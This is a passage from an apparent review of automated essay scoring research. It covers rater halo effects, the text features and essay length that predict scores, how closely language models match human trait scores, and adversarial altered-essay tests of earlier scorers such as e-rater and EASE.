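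Palermo measured the size of raters' errors but not their direction, which matters for training a scoring program. If raters tended to give too much credit for rare words, a program trained on their scores would do the same, and its close agreement with them would count in its favour. Expert-scored responses would then be a better check, provided the experts did not share that tendency.

### When separate scores move together

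Trait scores are a useful standard for an automated scorer's response to individual features only if raters judge the traits separately. In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike gave the name "halo effect" to a rater's tendency to let a general impression colour every specific judgement.

Humphry and Heldsinger (2014), in *Common Structural Design Features of Rubrics May Represent a Threat to Validity*, studied what looked like an extreme case in Western Australia. Each year about 200 raters scored some 87,000 stories by schoolchildren on nine criteria, most of which ranged from 0 to 7. The totals clustered around 9, 18 and 27 because so many children got nearly all 1s, all 2s or all 3s. About 55 per cent of the children got the same score on at least seven of the nine criteria.

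Humphry and Heldsinger first checked whether raters were carrying an impression from one criterion to the next. They had 27 raters score 632 stories, with each rater scoring only one criterion, so nine people scored each story without knowing the others' scores. The uniform patterns remained, and Humphry and Heldsinger ruled out a rater's general impression as the main cause. Their experiment shows that raters weren't just copying their own earlier scores. But nine people who read the same story can form similar impressions of it, and each might score a criterion accordingly.

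They next looked at the rubric. To get a 2 for form, a story needed a beginning and a complication, while a 2 for organisation required two or more connected ideas. A story that met the first description would almost always meet the second. Removing such overlaps helped only a little. They also made a larger change by abandoning the grid, in which most criteria had the same number of levels. The new rubric gave each criterion as many levels as its designers could distinguish in about 100 sample stories, with seven for vocabulary but only three for paragraphing. The peaks in the total scores, which had appeared five years in a row, were absent for the next three.

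This is strong evidence that a rubric's design can shape the scores, but it doesn't establish that raters had begun to judge each trait separately. Criteria with different numbers of levels change score at different points, so totals would spread out even if raters scored every criterion from one general impression. The redesign also replaced several of the criteria. The scores remained almost as consistent with one another, with an internal reliability index of 0.94, down from 0.96.

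The uniform scores could mean that raters compare whole essays with ones they remember, but a badly designed rubric would explain them at least as well. Either way, a model trained on the old vocabulary scores would measure general quality and label it vocabulary. Huang and colleagues' unselective results suggest that language models can blur traits in a similar way. A tester can check for this by worsening only an essay's vocabulary and seeing whether the score for organisation falls too.

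### Why readers scored language models' essays higher

A total score can also mislead even when the separate scores behind it are sound. Park and Han (2026), in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, analysed scores that three university students of Korean language and literature gave to 30 argumentative essays in Korean. Schoolchildren wrote six of the essays, and four language models, including GPT-4o, wrote the other 24. The raters used a 100-point rubric with 16 criteria. The models' essays averaged 71.79 points and the children's averaged 53.44.

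| Criterion | Models' average lead over students, in points |
|---|---|
| Spelling and related conventions | +4.72 |
| Register suited to the genre | +3.47 |
| Complete paragraphs | +2.47 |
| Sentence construction | +2.15 |
| Sufficient evidence | +2.06 |
| Seven other criteria together | about +8.5 |
| Avoiding repeated words | −0.06 |
| Creativity of expression | −0.75 |
| Natural Korean phrasing | −1.18 |
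| Creativity of content | −3.06 |
| **Total** | **+18.35** |

Spelling and register accounted for 44.7 per cent of the gap. Every reader gave every model's essay full marks for spelling, and 70 of the 72 register scores were also the maximum. The children did better on creativity and natural phrasing, but the readers barely agreed on these criteria. The reliability of the three readers' average, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.82 for the total, 0.41 for creativity of content and 0.23 for natural phrasing.

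The size of the gap depends partly on the rubric, which gave half its points to expression. The official Korean framework that the readers drew on gives expression 10 points out of 45. The models' essays still scored higher on average under the other weightings that Park and Han tried. The readers had also helped to write the rubric after learning which essays in an earlier batch came from models, and they guessed the source of each new essay as they scored it. Those guesses may have influenced some of their scores. The student sample had only two essays from each of three school levels, and the gap shrank from 24.75 points at elementary level to 8.63 at high school.

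Because the readers scored 16 criteria and added them up, the study provides little evidence about whether people integrate features into one judgement. It provides more evidence about using human scores as a standard. A program trained on these totals could learn a great deal about spelling and register, which the readers scored consistently, and very little about creativity. Its scores might closely match the readers' totals while leaving out a quality that the rubric rewards. Testing whether the program responds to creativity would first require readers who could agree on which essays were creative.

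## Which text features go with human and machine scores

Researchers measure features of essays and check which ones rise and fall with raters' scores, to see which qualities a program could learn from those scores. They usually report a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. Its square is the share of the variation in scores that the feature predicts, so a correlation of 0.5 means 25 per cent.

### Words, sentences and links between ideas

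Crossley (2020), in *Linguistic features in writing quality and development*, reviewed decades of this research. In the clearest results, which concern lexical sophistication, essays with rarer, longer and less familiar words tend to get higher scores, whether the writers are native speakers or learners. With phrases, native speakers score higher if they use uncommon ones, while learners score higher if they use the ones common among native speakers, perhaps because a learner's uncommon phrase is often a mistake. Software can't easily tell a rare word from an error. Crossley gives the example "Eating wit friends is important", in which a program would count "wit" as an infrequent word.

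The usual measure of syntactic complexity has been the average length of a main clause plus its dependent clauses. It gives the same value to *The early bus from the north side of town was late* and *Because it had snowed all night, the bus was very late*, since each has eleven words. But the first puts its detail in a noun phrase, which is typical of academic writing, while the second adds a clause, which is typical of speech. Finer measures do better. Higher-scoring essays tend to have longer noun phrases and more words before the main verb, although some studies found no relationship.

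The results for cohesion depend on the writer's age. Among young children, links between neighbouring sentences go with higher scores. Among older students, studies have found positive, negative and no correlations between these links and scores, while links between paragraphs fairly consistently go with higher scores. A program that rewards connecting words might therefore work for primary school essays but give misleading scores to university essays.

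In the studies Crossley describes, small sets of such features predicted between 22 and 65 per cent of the variation in scores. Crossley left essay length out of the review but acknowledged that it is probably the strongest predictor.

### How correlated features hide one another

Crossley and Kim (2022), in *Linguistic Features of Writing Quality and Development*, analysed 500 essays by 250 students at an American university. Students had 25 minutes per essay, answering an old SAT prompt at the start of a writing course and a different prompt at the end. Eleven features together predicted 59 per cent of the variation in the raters' scores. The strongest predictor measured whether an essay's words were more common in high-scoring essays than in low-scoring ones. Crossley and Kim don't mention using separate essays to calculate it, and if they used the same ones, part of the 59 per cent is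 circular. The second strongest predictor was the overlap of nouns and pronouns between paragraphs. Grammatical errors were also among the eleven, but had the weakest statistical support.

Raters may have considered a feature even if it is absent from such a list. Crossley and Kim dropped any feature if the others could predict more than 80 per cent of its variation. This is standard practice, but it can make the choice of which features to keep rather arbitrary. Suppose the number of reasons in an essay and the number of examples each correlate with the score at 0.6, and with each other at 0.9. Either one alone predicts 36 per cent of the variation in scores, and the two together predict 38 per cent. A researcher who starts with reasons will find that examples add almost nothing and may drop them, even if the raters cared only about examples.

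Leaving a feature out doesn't remove its influence. Crossley and Kim excluded length because they wanted to study language and regarded word count as a sign of fluency. But one of their eleven findings is that better essays repeat their adverbs more, which is an odd thing for a rater to reward. They measured repetition with a type-token ratio, which tends to fall as a text gets longer, so longer essays would show this pattern automatically. The overlap between paragraphs could also reflect length, since longer paragraphs have more nouns to share. It is therefore unclear how much of the 59 per cent is due to length.

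### The charge that length drives scores

Les Perelman, who had tested e-rater with nonsense essays, centred his case against automated scoring on length. In *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, he argues that automated scores are largely a function of length, and that this can pass for valid scoring because the tests are short and timed. Students who have 25 minutes to write about something they have never considered differ mainly in how much they write. He compared the relation between length and human scores under different conditions. The last column of the table below converts his percentages to correlations.

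| Conditions | Share of score variation that length predicts | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 40–60% | 0.63–0.77 |
| One hour | About 20% | About 0.45 |
| 72 hours | 10% or less | 0.32 or less |
| Untimed psychology essay, limit of 1,250 words | 1.7% | 0.13 |

These figures come from different tests, students and raters, so the trend may not be due to time alone. A word limit by itself also weakens the correlation, because length can't predict much if nearly everyone writes close to 1,250 words.

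E-rater measures development by the average length of a discourse unit. Perelman argues that this measure treats writing more words about an idea as developing it. He cites the Educational Testing Service's own research, in which the measures of organisation and development followed word count so closely that the researchers could replace both with it.

Barkaoui and Woodworth (2023), in *An exploratory study of the construct measured by automated writing scores*, compared e-rater's scores with human judgements of separate writing qualities. The 192 essays were by 48 Chinese high school students, who each wrote a TOEFL opinion essay and a TOEFL summary before and after nine months of English classes. Eleven experienced teachers scored the qualities. Barkaoui and Woodworth varied which essays each teacher saw for each quality, to limit the halo effect. E-rater's scores had correlations with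 word count of between 0.83 and 0.89.

The table gives the same correlation for the human ratings across the two tasks and two occasions. Its last two columns show how closely pairs of raters agreed, first as a plain correlation and then as a partial correlation, which estimates their agreement on essays of equal length.

| Quality | Correlation with length | Agreement between raters | Agreement at equal length |
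|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of language | 0.06 to 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Formal register | −0.03 to 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Cohesion | 0.44 to 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Coherence | 0.62 to 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Organisation | 0.51 to 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Writer's voice | 0.45 to 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| Argument (opinion essay only) | 0.57 to 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Use of sources (summary only) | 0.71 to 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.74 |

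Barkaoui and Woodworth also had ratings of linking phrases, making 32 comparisons between e-rater and a human rating. E-rater's scores correlated significantly with the human ratings in 29 of them, but in only 8 after controlling for length. With that control, e-rater's scores did not correlate significantly with argument quality, cohesion or organisation on either occasion. With 48 students, a partial correlation has to exceed about 0.29 to be significant, so the study may have been too small to detect a remaining relation between e-rater's scores and these qualities.

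### Development or irrelevance

In the same table, teachers who judged only the argument, or only the use of sources, gave higher ratings to longer essays, which is the best defence of length as a scoring feature. This makes sense because a student who gives three reasons with examples needs more words than one who gives a single reason without any. Length had much less to do with accuracy or register, which don't require more words. If the rubric asks for development, a scorer that measures it properly will produce scores that correlate with length.

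Controlling for length removes the effect of padding, but also that of the extra reasons and examples that made some essays longer. The fall from 29 significant correlations to 8 therefore probably understates how closely e-rater's scores tracked good writing. It does show that, in these essays, e-rater's apparent sensitivity to most qualities can't be separated from its sensitivity to word count. Human raters' agreement about voice also halved after controlling for length, so they may have perceived a stronger voice in longer essays.

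A correlation between length and score is harmless if longer essays score higher because they contain more reasons and examples. It is a fault if the scorer rewards length itself, because students can then raise their scores by padding. Researchers can't tell these cases apart from finished essays alone, but they can by lengthening an essay without developing it and checking whether its score rises.

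### Language models and length

Language models' scores appear to be less tied to essay length than human raters' scores are. Rangel and Davalos found that human scores on ASAP 2.0 correlated with length at 0.73, while the 18 open-weight models had a median correlation of 0.42 and none exceeded 0.51. The average human score rose from 1.88 for the shortest fifth of the essays to 4.07 for the longest fifth. The typical model scored the shortest fifth about half a point too high and the longest fifth about 0.8 points too low.

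If both sets of scores correlate with length, some of the agreement between models and raters could come from length alone. The partial correlation removes that part:

$$r_{HM \cdot L} = \frac{r_{HM} - r_{HL}\,r_{ML}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{HL}^2)(1 - r_{ML}^2)}}$$

Here $H$ is the human score, $M$ the model's score and $L$ the length. The median correlation between model and human scores was 0.53. If length were their only connection, the expected correlation would be 0.73 × 0.42 ≈ 0.31, which leaves about 0.22. The denominator rescales this to allow for the variation in both sets of scores that length has already taken up:

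$$\frac{0.53 - 0.73 \times 0.42}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.73^2)(1 - 0.42^2)}} = \frac{0.223}{0.620} \approx 0.36$$

Rangel and Davalos also report a median of 0.36, though medians from 18 models need not fit together this neatly. A typical model therefore still puts essays of similar length in something like the raters' order. It uses something other than length to predict about 13 per cent of the variation that remains in the human scores. The calculation doesn't identify what that is, and it could be the argument or the spelling.

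Rangel and Davalos suggest that models which give length less weight may be closer to the construct in the rubric. But random error could also explain the numbers. If a model's scores were the raters' scores plus errors unrelated to length, with enough error to lower its correlation with the raters to 0.53, its correlation with length would be about 0.53 × 0.73 ≈ 0.39, close to the real median of 0.42. Any scorer that agreed this weakly with the raters would appear to give length less weight than they do. Models that avoid extreme scores would also tend to make the errors seen on short and long essays, because most very short essays deserve a low score and most very long ones got a high score.

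The pattern seems to differ in other datasets. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* reports how essay length correlates with human scores and with scores from Llama 3.1 70B, an older open-weight model, on three collections. One of these, DREsS, consists of essays in English as a foreign language.

| Collection | Human scores and length | Model scores and length |
|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
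| DREsS | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| ELLIPSE | 0.18 | 0.33 |

On ELLIPSE, the model's scores followed length more closely than the raters' did, and weak agreement between the model and the raters can't explain the difference. The link between length and human scores varies widely from one test to another, while the link between length and the model's scores varies much less. Rangel and Davalos found a similar pattern within ASAP 2.0, where models agreed best with raters on the prompts whose human scores depended least on length, although there were only seven prompts. Without scored examples, a model has no basis for adjusting to how much length matters on a particular test. Neither link shows how much length should matter.

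Adding length back in can raise agreement with human scores. Rangel and Davalos combined the three best models' scores with word count, using 100 human-scored essays to set the weights and cut-offs. QWK rose to 0.758, slightly above the QWK between two human raters. They still advise against using length as a scoring feature for consequential decisions, because doing so partly copies the raters' reliance on it.

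### Which traits language models match

Trait scores allow a closer comparison than a single overall score. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* reports how well Llama 3.1 70B matched human trait scores on two essay collections, both scored from 1 to 5. The prompt included only the trait names, and adding the full rubric lowered agreement on every trait except DREsS content.

| Trait | QWK | Model's average score minus human average | Estimated correlation |
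|---|---|---|---|
| ELLIPSE: cohesion | 0.57 | −0.12 | 0.58 |
| ELLIPSE: syntax | 0.41 | −0.48 | 0.55 |
| ELLIPSE: vocabulary | 0.28 | −0.55 | 0.44 |
| ELLIPSE: phraseology | 0.25 | −0.74 | 0.47 |
| ELLIPSE: conventions | 0.22 | −1.05 | 0.52 |
| ELLIPSE: grammar | 0.20 | −1.04 | 0.50 |
| DREsS: language | 0.46 | −0.50 | 0.56 |
| DREsS: organisation | 0.39 | −0.24 | 0.42 |
| DREsS: content | 0.39 | +0.18 | 0.42 |

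Judging by QWK, the model matched cohesion well and was poor at grammar and conventions. But QWK falls if a scorer is consistently harsh, even when it ranks the essays correctly. The estimates in the last column separate ranking from harshness, using the relation

$$\text{QWK} = \frac{2\,r\,s_h\,s_m}{s_h^2 + s_m^2 + b^2}$$

where $r$ is the correlation, $s_h$ and $s_m$ are the standard deviations of the human and model scores, and $b$ is the average difference between them. For grammar, the published values are 0.69, 0.54 and −1.04, so a QWK of 0.203 implies a correlation of about 0.50. Adding a point to every grammar score would raise QWK to nearly 0.5.

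The model's main problem with grammar was therefore that it scored too harshly. It may have penalised errors that the raters forgave when the meaning was clear. Its ranking of ELLIPSE essays was weakest on vocabulary, perhaps partly because the human scores varied least on that trait, which tends to lower a correlation. Its content and organisation scores on DREsS are harder to correct, because the model ranked the essays differently from the raters without being especially harsh or lenient. The DREsS results also count against any general rule that language models judge content and organisation well and language badly.

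Newer models have not obviously solved the problem of severity. Rao and Callison-Burch tested three language models on ELLIPSE in autumn 2026. Averaged over the traits, the models gave exactly the human score between 14 and 30 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for individual raters. This is partly because they rounded up the 47 per cent of averaged human scores that fell halfway between two levels, which would make any judge look nearly a quarter of a point harsher.

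A good match on every trait would not prove that a model scores the traits separately. The estimated correlations for the six ELLIPSE traits are all between 0.44 and 0.58, and a model that gave each essay one overall score and repeated it for all six traits could produce similar correlations. A better check is whether the model's grammar scores correlate more strongly with the raters' grammar scores than with the raters' cohesion scores.

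### A French scorer with the right correlations

The most thorough recent study concerns the *Test de connaissance du français*, a French test that candidates take for purposes such as immigration and citizenship. Wilkens, Cardon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification*, trained eight kinds of scoring model on 27,683 essays from the test. All eight used CamemBERT, a French relative of BERT, and most also used 48 measured features of the language. Raters had placed the candidates on the six levels of the European framework, from A1 for beginners to C2. These are some of the features' correlations with the levels:

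| Feature | Correlation with level |
|---|---|
| Language errors of all kinds | −0.79 |
| Grammatical errors | −0.73 |
| Variety of vocabulary | 0.64 |
| Share of words from the beginners' list | −0.61 |
| Syllables per word | 0.60 |
| Depth of sentence structure | 0.52 |
| Text coherence | 0.46 |
| Sentence length | 0.43 |

The models did very well by the usual standards. On a separate set of 961 essays, each scored by at least nine raters, the best model reached a QWK of 0.92, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for raters picked at random from the pool. The models' scores and the official levels had nearly the same correlations with the 48 features, differing by 0.03 or less on average. Wilkens and colleagues take this as a sign that models and raters apply the rubric in similar ways.

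Wilkens and colleagues' analysis of the best model's mistakes gives a reason for doubt. They marked up the errors in 308 essays by hand and compared them with how far the model had missed the correct level. At A1 and A2, the model tended to overrate essays with few misspellings and other word-level errors (correlations of −0.53 and −0.45). At C2, it did worse on essays with more of these errors. There was no clear relation at B1, B2 or C1. They conclude that the model may rely heavily on word-level errors to recognise the lowest and highest levels.

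Two essays show how this can lower a candidate's score. In one, the writer tells a friend about a burglary in fluent but badly misspelt French. Raters placed it at B1, but the model placed it two levels lower, at A1. In the other, the writer typed *è* for nearly every *e*, possibly because of a keyboard problem. French readers could follow it easily and placed it at B1 or B2, but the model again gave it A1.

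Spelling and proficiency usually improve together, so a scorer that gave spelling too much weight would still give most candidates the right level. Its scores would also correlate with vocabulary, sentence depth and coherence roughly as the raters' scores do.

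## Altered-essay experiments on scorers built before large language models

A researcher could test whether spelling alone lowered the two French candidates' levels by correcting the spelling in each essay and having the model score it again. Researchers have run similar experiments on scoring programs since about 2001. Those from the first twenty years tested programs that predate LLM scorers, so their results are now of historical interest, but researchers who alter essays today have the same difficulties interpreting their results.

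### Essays written to fool e-rater

In *Stumping E-Rater*, an early test that ETS published of its own program, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) invited writing specialists and others to write essays that e-rater would misjudge. They concluded that e-rater, and perhaps other programs, might not score essays accurately as the only scorer in a high-stakes test. One weakness was repetition, but Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2014) later reported, in a short chapter also titled *Stumping e-rater*, that newer versions flag essays with such repetition and pass them to human raters instead of scoring them.

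Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, describes a more extreme test. In 2014 he and three undergraduates wrote the Basic Automatic BS Essay Language (BABEL) generator, which turns one to three keywords into an essay of impressive-sounding nonsense. After four weekly meetings, they had a program whose essays scored well on all four scorers they could access, including e-rater and EASE. One essay that got e-rater's top score contains the claim that "theatre is the most fundamental analysis of human life".

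To test e-rater, Perelman submitted 19 pairs of BABEL essays to a paid practice site for the GRE. Their scores ranged from 4 to 6 out of 6, slightly wider than the 5s and 6s that Kabra and colleagues recall, and 16 of the 38 essays got a 6. He had lengthened some essays by mixing paragraphs from two BABEL outputs. Length may have helped a good deal, since 14 of the 16 essays that got a 6 had between 950 and 999 words. The results show that e-rater could give full marks to a meaningless essay. They do not show which features were responsible, because a BABEL essay lacks sense, argument and evidence all at once while keeping long words and correct spelling.

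ETS responded with a method for flagging BABEL essays, developed by Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018). They remarked that developers can't think of every weakness and rely partly on the writing community to find them. Perelman replied that they had solved a problem that did not exist, since no student can run BABEL in an examination room. He also noted that a newer version of e-rater still gave the flagged essays moderate to high scores. Almost all of them got a 5 on what was probably the TOEFL summary task.

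Perelman's real worry was that students would memorise long words and pad their essays. The evidence that this raises scores is weaker than the evidence from BABEL. In an earlier ETS study that he cites, replacing 5 per cent of an essay's words with longer, rarer ones raised e-rater's scores only modestly. He objects that 5 per cent is just ten words in a 200-word essay, which is fair, but a student who has to write something sensible may not manage many more.

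### Fifteen alterations and five scorers

Inviting people to fool a program is a good way to find unexpected weaknesses. It is a poor way to compare programs, because each one faces different essays. Kabra and colleagues instead used software to alter the same ASAP essays for every scorer. The team also reported these experiments under another title, with its authors in a different order, as Kumar, Bhatia and colleagues (2020), in *Calling Out Bluff*. They tested five scorers on all eight prompts:

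| Scorer | How it works |
|---|---|
| EASE | Uses hand-designed features, such as short word sequences and overlap with the prompt; came third of 154 teams in the ASAP competition |
| LSTM-MoT (2016) | Neural network that processes the words in order and averages its internal states over the essay |
| Memory-Nets (2017) | Compares each essay with stored sample responses for each grade |
| SkipFlow (2018) | Neural network that compares its internal states at different points in the essay, to capture coherence |
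| BERT scorer (2019) | Combines ratings of meaning, coherence and relevance with hand-designed features; its training included essays with reordered paragraphs and essays on the wrong prompt |

The software altered essays by set amounts, mostly 10 to 25 per cent of their length, and in most tests it could make the change at the beginning, middle or end. The fifteen tests cover four types of alteration.

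| Operation | What the software does | Feature the test stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Add | Inserts encyclopedia sentences on the essay's topic | Development of the topic |
| Add | Inserts encyclopedia sentences on another topic | Relevance |
| Add | Repeats some of the student's sentences | Development |
| Add | Inserts song lyrics | Relevance |
| Add | Inserts lines from political speeches | Relevance, despite a polished style |
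| Add | Copies sentences from the reading passage | Content, as opposed to matching keywords |
| Add | Inserts true facts | Relevance |
| Add | Inserts false statements | Factuality |
| Delete | Removes the opening | Development |
| Delete | Removes the ending | Development and conclusion |
| Delete | Removes sentences at random | Organisation |
| Modify | Introduces grammatical errors | Grammar |
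| Modify | Swaps words for ill-fitting synonyms | Lexical sophistication |
| Modify | Shuffles the sentences | Coherence and organisation |
| Generate | Replaces the essay with BABEL output | Meaning as a whole |

Kumar and colleagues wanted every alteration to be something a person would notice and mark down. Researchers trying to fool AI systems usually do the opposite, making a change too small for people to see and checking whether the system's answer changes.

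### Counting rises and falls

For each test, Kumar and colleagues compare a scorer's result for the original essay with its result for the altered one. Suppose five essays on a scale from 0 to 4 change by +1, −2, 0, +1 and −1 points after an alteration. The main measures come out as follows:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of scores raised | 2 ÷ 5 | 40% |
| Share of scores lowered | 2 ÷ 5 | 40% |
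| Mean change | (1 − 2 + 0 + 1 − 1) ÷ 5 | −0.2 points |
| Average rise, among raised scores | (1 + 1) ÷ 2 | 1 point |
| Average fall, among lowered scores | (2 + 1) ÷ 2 | 1.5 points |

The eight prompts have different scales, so the published results are percentages of the scale. A mean change of −0.2 points on a four-point range is −5 per cent. Judged by that figure, the scorer seems to hardly react, although four of the five scores changed, so the mean should be read alongside the other measures.

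The published formulas subtract the altered score from the original, so a fall in score counts as positive. They also divide the total rise by the number of all essays, but the results make sense only if it is divided by the number of essays whose scores rose. LSTM-MoT gave higher scores to 8.6 per cent of essays after text was added, and its average rise was 6.1 per cent of the scale. If that average covered all the essays, those that rose would have gained 71 per cent of the scale on average.

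### How the five scorers differed

The table shows the share of scores that rose and the average size of the rises and of the falls, each as a percentage of the scale. Kumar and colleagues report EASE's share for all the tests combined but give no overall share for SkipFlow.

| Scorer | Share raised by additions | Average rise, additions | Average fall, additions | Average rise, deletions | Average fall, deletions |
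|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM-MoT | 8.6% | 6.1 | 27 | 5.9 | 26.4 |
| BERT scorer | 36.5% | 14.5 | 23.5 | 14.4 | 23.8 |
| Memory-Nets | about 50% | about 30 | 20 | 30 | 21 |
| SkipFlow | – | 8.7 | 6.9 | 7.6 | 6.6 |
| EASE | 80.3% (all tests) | 12 | 6.2 | 9.8 | 5.9 |

EASE and SkipFlow showed overstability most clearly. EASE scored about four in five altered essays higher than the originals, but the changes were small. Its average rise of 12 per cent is less than half a point on a scale from 0 to 4. Scores from Memory-Nets changed a great deal, but rose about as often as they fell, as if the alterations had only added noise.

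The criticism does not apply to LSTM-MoT. It raised 8.6 per cent of scores, from which Kumar and colleagues infer that the other 91.4 per cent fell. Some may have stayed the same, as in the five-essay example, where 60 per cent of scores did not rise but only 40 per cent fell. If ties were rare, as they would be with unrounded scores, LSTM-MoT lowered about nine in ten essays' scores. Its mean change was then roughly −24 per cent of the scale, close to the average drop of 30 per cent among the people surveyed. The general conclusion that all five scorers largely keep the original score and the abstract's statement that unrelated material raises scores on average both leave out this difference.

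In the table, each scorer responded almost identically to deletions and additions, even though deletions shorten an essay and additions usually lengthen it. Each scorer may have a typical response to any disruption, or something in the procedure, such as a difference in how the software prepared the original and altered essays, may have shifted the scores whatever the alteration was. Testing a harmless alteration, such as a careful paraphrase, would have helped to separate these explanations. In all fifteen tests the score is supposed to fall, so a scorer that marked down every altered essay, for any reason, would appear to perform very well.

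Results also varied by prompt. Average changes on the four reading-comprehension prompts were about 11 percentage points larger than on the argument and narrative prompts. Prompt 4 had the largest changes and prompt 8 the smallest. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the scorers are most overstable on prompts 1, 2, 7 and 8, and suggest that short answers lose more when sentences are removed. The score scales may also contribute to these differences if the software rounded the scores, because one point is a much larger share of the scale on prompt 4 than on prompt 8.

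### Grammar, sentence order and facts

Adding grammatical errors lowered scores most consistently. Four of the five scorers mostly lowered their scores for these errors, and the drops were about 4 percentage points larger than for ill-fitting synonyms. The fifth, EASE, raised the scores of 83 per cent of the essays with added errors.

Even this result mixes grammar with other features. The software made some essays ungrammatical by reordering subjects, verbs and objects. In others it broke articles and verb agreement and then added informal abbreviations, turning "Anita is going to the park for a walk" into "anita go 2 an park 4 the walk". The altered sentence also has a missing capital, non-standard spelling and the wrong register. A scorer that cannot detect verb agreement errors might still lower the essay's score because "2" and "4" rarely appear in good essays.

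On most prompts, shuffling the sentences lowered scores by less than breaking the grammar did. How much it should lower them depends on the essay. The shuffled version of one answer about a cyclist begins "Another reason is because the road turned into hills", before the student has given any reason. But the average answer to prompt 4 has only four or five sentences, and if each one makes a separate point, reordering them may do little harm.

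The tests with true and false statements are the hardest to interpret. The software inserted the false claims that water is made of chlorine and that green tea comes from cocoa beans into an essay about the cyclist. It inserted the true fact that a newborn panda is smaller than a mouse into an essay about computers. Both insertions are off topic, so both test relevance. Kumar and colleagues accept that true additions should also lower the score, but expect false ones to lower it more. The effect of falsehood would therefore be the difference between the two reductions in score.

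They nevertheless treat the lower scores after false statements were added as a sign of "fact-checking capabilities". Only about 30 per cent of the essays with false statements got a higher score, although with EASE and Memory-Nets around half did on four of the prompts. But the scores could have fallen only because the added statements were irrelevant. A fairer test would insert "Water is made of chlorine" into one copy of an essay and "Water is made of hydrogen and oxygen" into another, and compare the scores.

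### One alteration, several changes

Most of the other tests also change more than the feature they are meant to test. When the software adds two encyclopedia sentences about fireworks to the cycling essay, the essay becomes less relevant and less coherent. But the added sentences are well edited, with correct spelling and fairly advanced vocabulary, so they lower the essay's error rate if the student's own sentences contain many errors. A scorer that adds up features could measure all these changes correctly and still give the essay a higher score. Deleting sentences can also remove errors along with ideas.

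Kumar and colleagues examined one confound, length, by comparing additions that made the essay longer with additions that kept it at its original length. The share of scores that rose was about 6 percentage points higher in the longer essays for additions at the beginning and 3 points higher for additions at the end, with no difference for additions in the middle. Length therefore explains some of the rises but probably not most.

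Their tests allow a similar check on relevance because they include adding encyclopedia sentences about the essay's topic and about another topic. The two kinds of sentence have much the same style, so any difference between their effects on the score would mostly reflect relevance. The averages for each scorer can't show this difference because they pool all eight kinds of addition.

### Do the scorers reward nonsense?

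Kumar and colleagues write that almost all the models gave BABEL essays at least 60 per cent of the scoring range. Their own table of scores does not support this. Converted to percentages of each prompt's range, the scores are:

| Scorer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM-MoT | 51 | 30 | 57 | 37 | 55 | 30 | 46 | 57 |
| SkipFlow | 40 | 20 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 33 | 40 | 37 |
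| EASE | 80 | 68 | 67 | 67 | 75 | 30 | 64 | 72 |
| Memory-Nets | 64 | 60 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 61 | 67 |
| BERT scorer | 88 | 92 | 93 | 97 | 95 | 95 | 87 | 88 |

The claim of at least 60 per cent holds for only 23 of the 40 scores. Memory-Nets and the BERT scorer reach that level on every prompt, and EASE does on every prompt except the sixth. LSTM-MoT and SkipFlow never reach it. Kumar and colleagues also set a standard of zero, which is impossible on prompts 1 and 2 because the lowest possible scores there are 2 and 1.

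Still, even SkipFlow's 20 to 40 per cent is too high for meaningless text. The BERT scorer's results are the most surprising, because its developers had trained it to recognise disordered and irrelevant essays. It may have missed the BABEL essays because they contain keywords from the prompt, which could make them look relevant.

### The survey of 200 people

The detailed results in *Calling Out Bluff* do not match the statement by Kabra and colleagues that people always scored the altered version lower. One group saw the original essay with its score and then scored the altered version. A second group scored both versions. Kumar and colleagues call these people annotators and do not describe them as trained raters. The published results combine the two groups, so readers cannot check whether seeing the original score made people harsher.

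| Alteration | Average drop in score | People who lowered the score | People who raised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical errors | 39.5% | 91.3% | 6.2% |
| Encyclopedia sentences on the topic | 38.2% | 87.2% | 11.3% |
| Random deletion | 38.2% | 87.2% | 11.3% |
| Song lyrics | 32.8% | 91.8% | 3.2% |
| True facts | 29.2% | 88.6% | 8.6% |
| Shuffled sentences | 24.2% | 68.6% | 14.5% |
| False statements | 23.9% | 79.9% | 10.6% |
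| Repeated sentences | 15.6% | 71.6% | 13.6% |

Most people lowered their scores, but on every test some did not. When sentences were shuffled, 14.5 per cent of people raised the score and 16.9 per cent left it unchanged. A scorer that matched these people would lower about seven in ten scores for shuffled essays.

The rows for encyclopedia sentences and random deletion have identical figures, to a decimal place, in all three columns. Two such different alterations are unlikely to have produced the same results, so a copying error seems more probable. If so, at least one row is wrong, and the table does not show which.

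The survey also gives little evidence that readers track factuality. People lowered their scores by 29.2 per cent for true facts and by 23.9 per cent for false statements. Their common reasons for marking down the false statements were relevance and organisation. However, they had to choose reasons from a list based on the ASAP rubrics, which may not have included "untrue".

The survey covers only eight of the fifteen tests. Kumar and colleagues chose those in which the models' scores had fallen most clearly, to show that people lowered their scores by more. For the other seven, which include ill-fitting synonyms, missing openings and missing endings, the researchers relied on their own judgement that the score should fall.

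### Retraining on altered essays

Kumar and colleagues tried to correct scorers that ignore damage by training them on damaged essays, using four prompts and five of the alterations. The training essays were half originals and half altered copies. Each copy's target score was the original score minus the average drop from the survey (2 points for broken grammar). The researchers then tested the retrained models on the kind of alteration used in training and on other kinds.

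They describe the gains from retraining as marginal, but even that may overstate them. They report that retraining increased the share of altered essays with higher scores, which is a change for the worse by their own definition. Because they present this increase as an improvement, they may have confused their labels.

The design probably limited what the models could learn. Every essay with broken grammar lost the same number of points, whether the original was strong or weak. A model could therefore fit the training data by learning to recognise the software's changes and subtract 2, without getting better at judging how much a student's errors matter. The BERT scorer also gave BABEL essays high marks, which suggests that training against one kind of bad essay need not help with another.

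### Too stable and too sensitive

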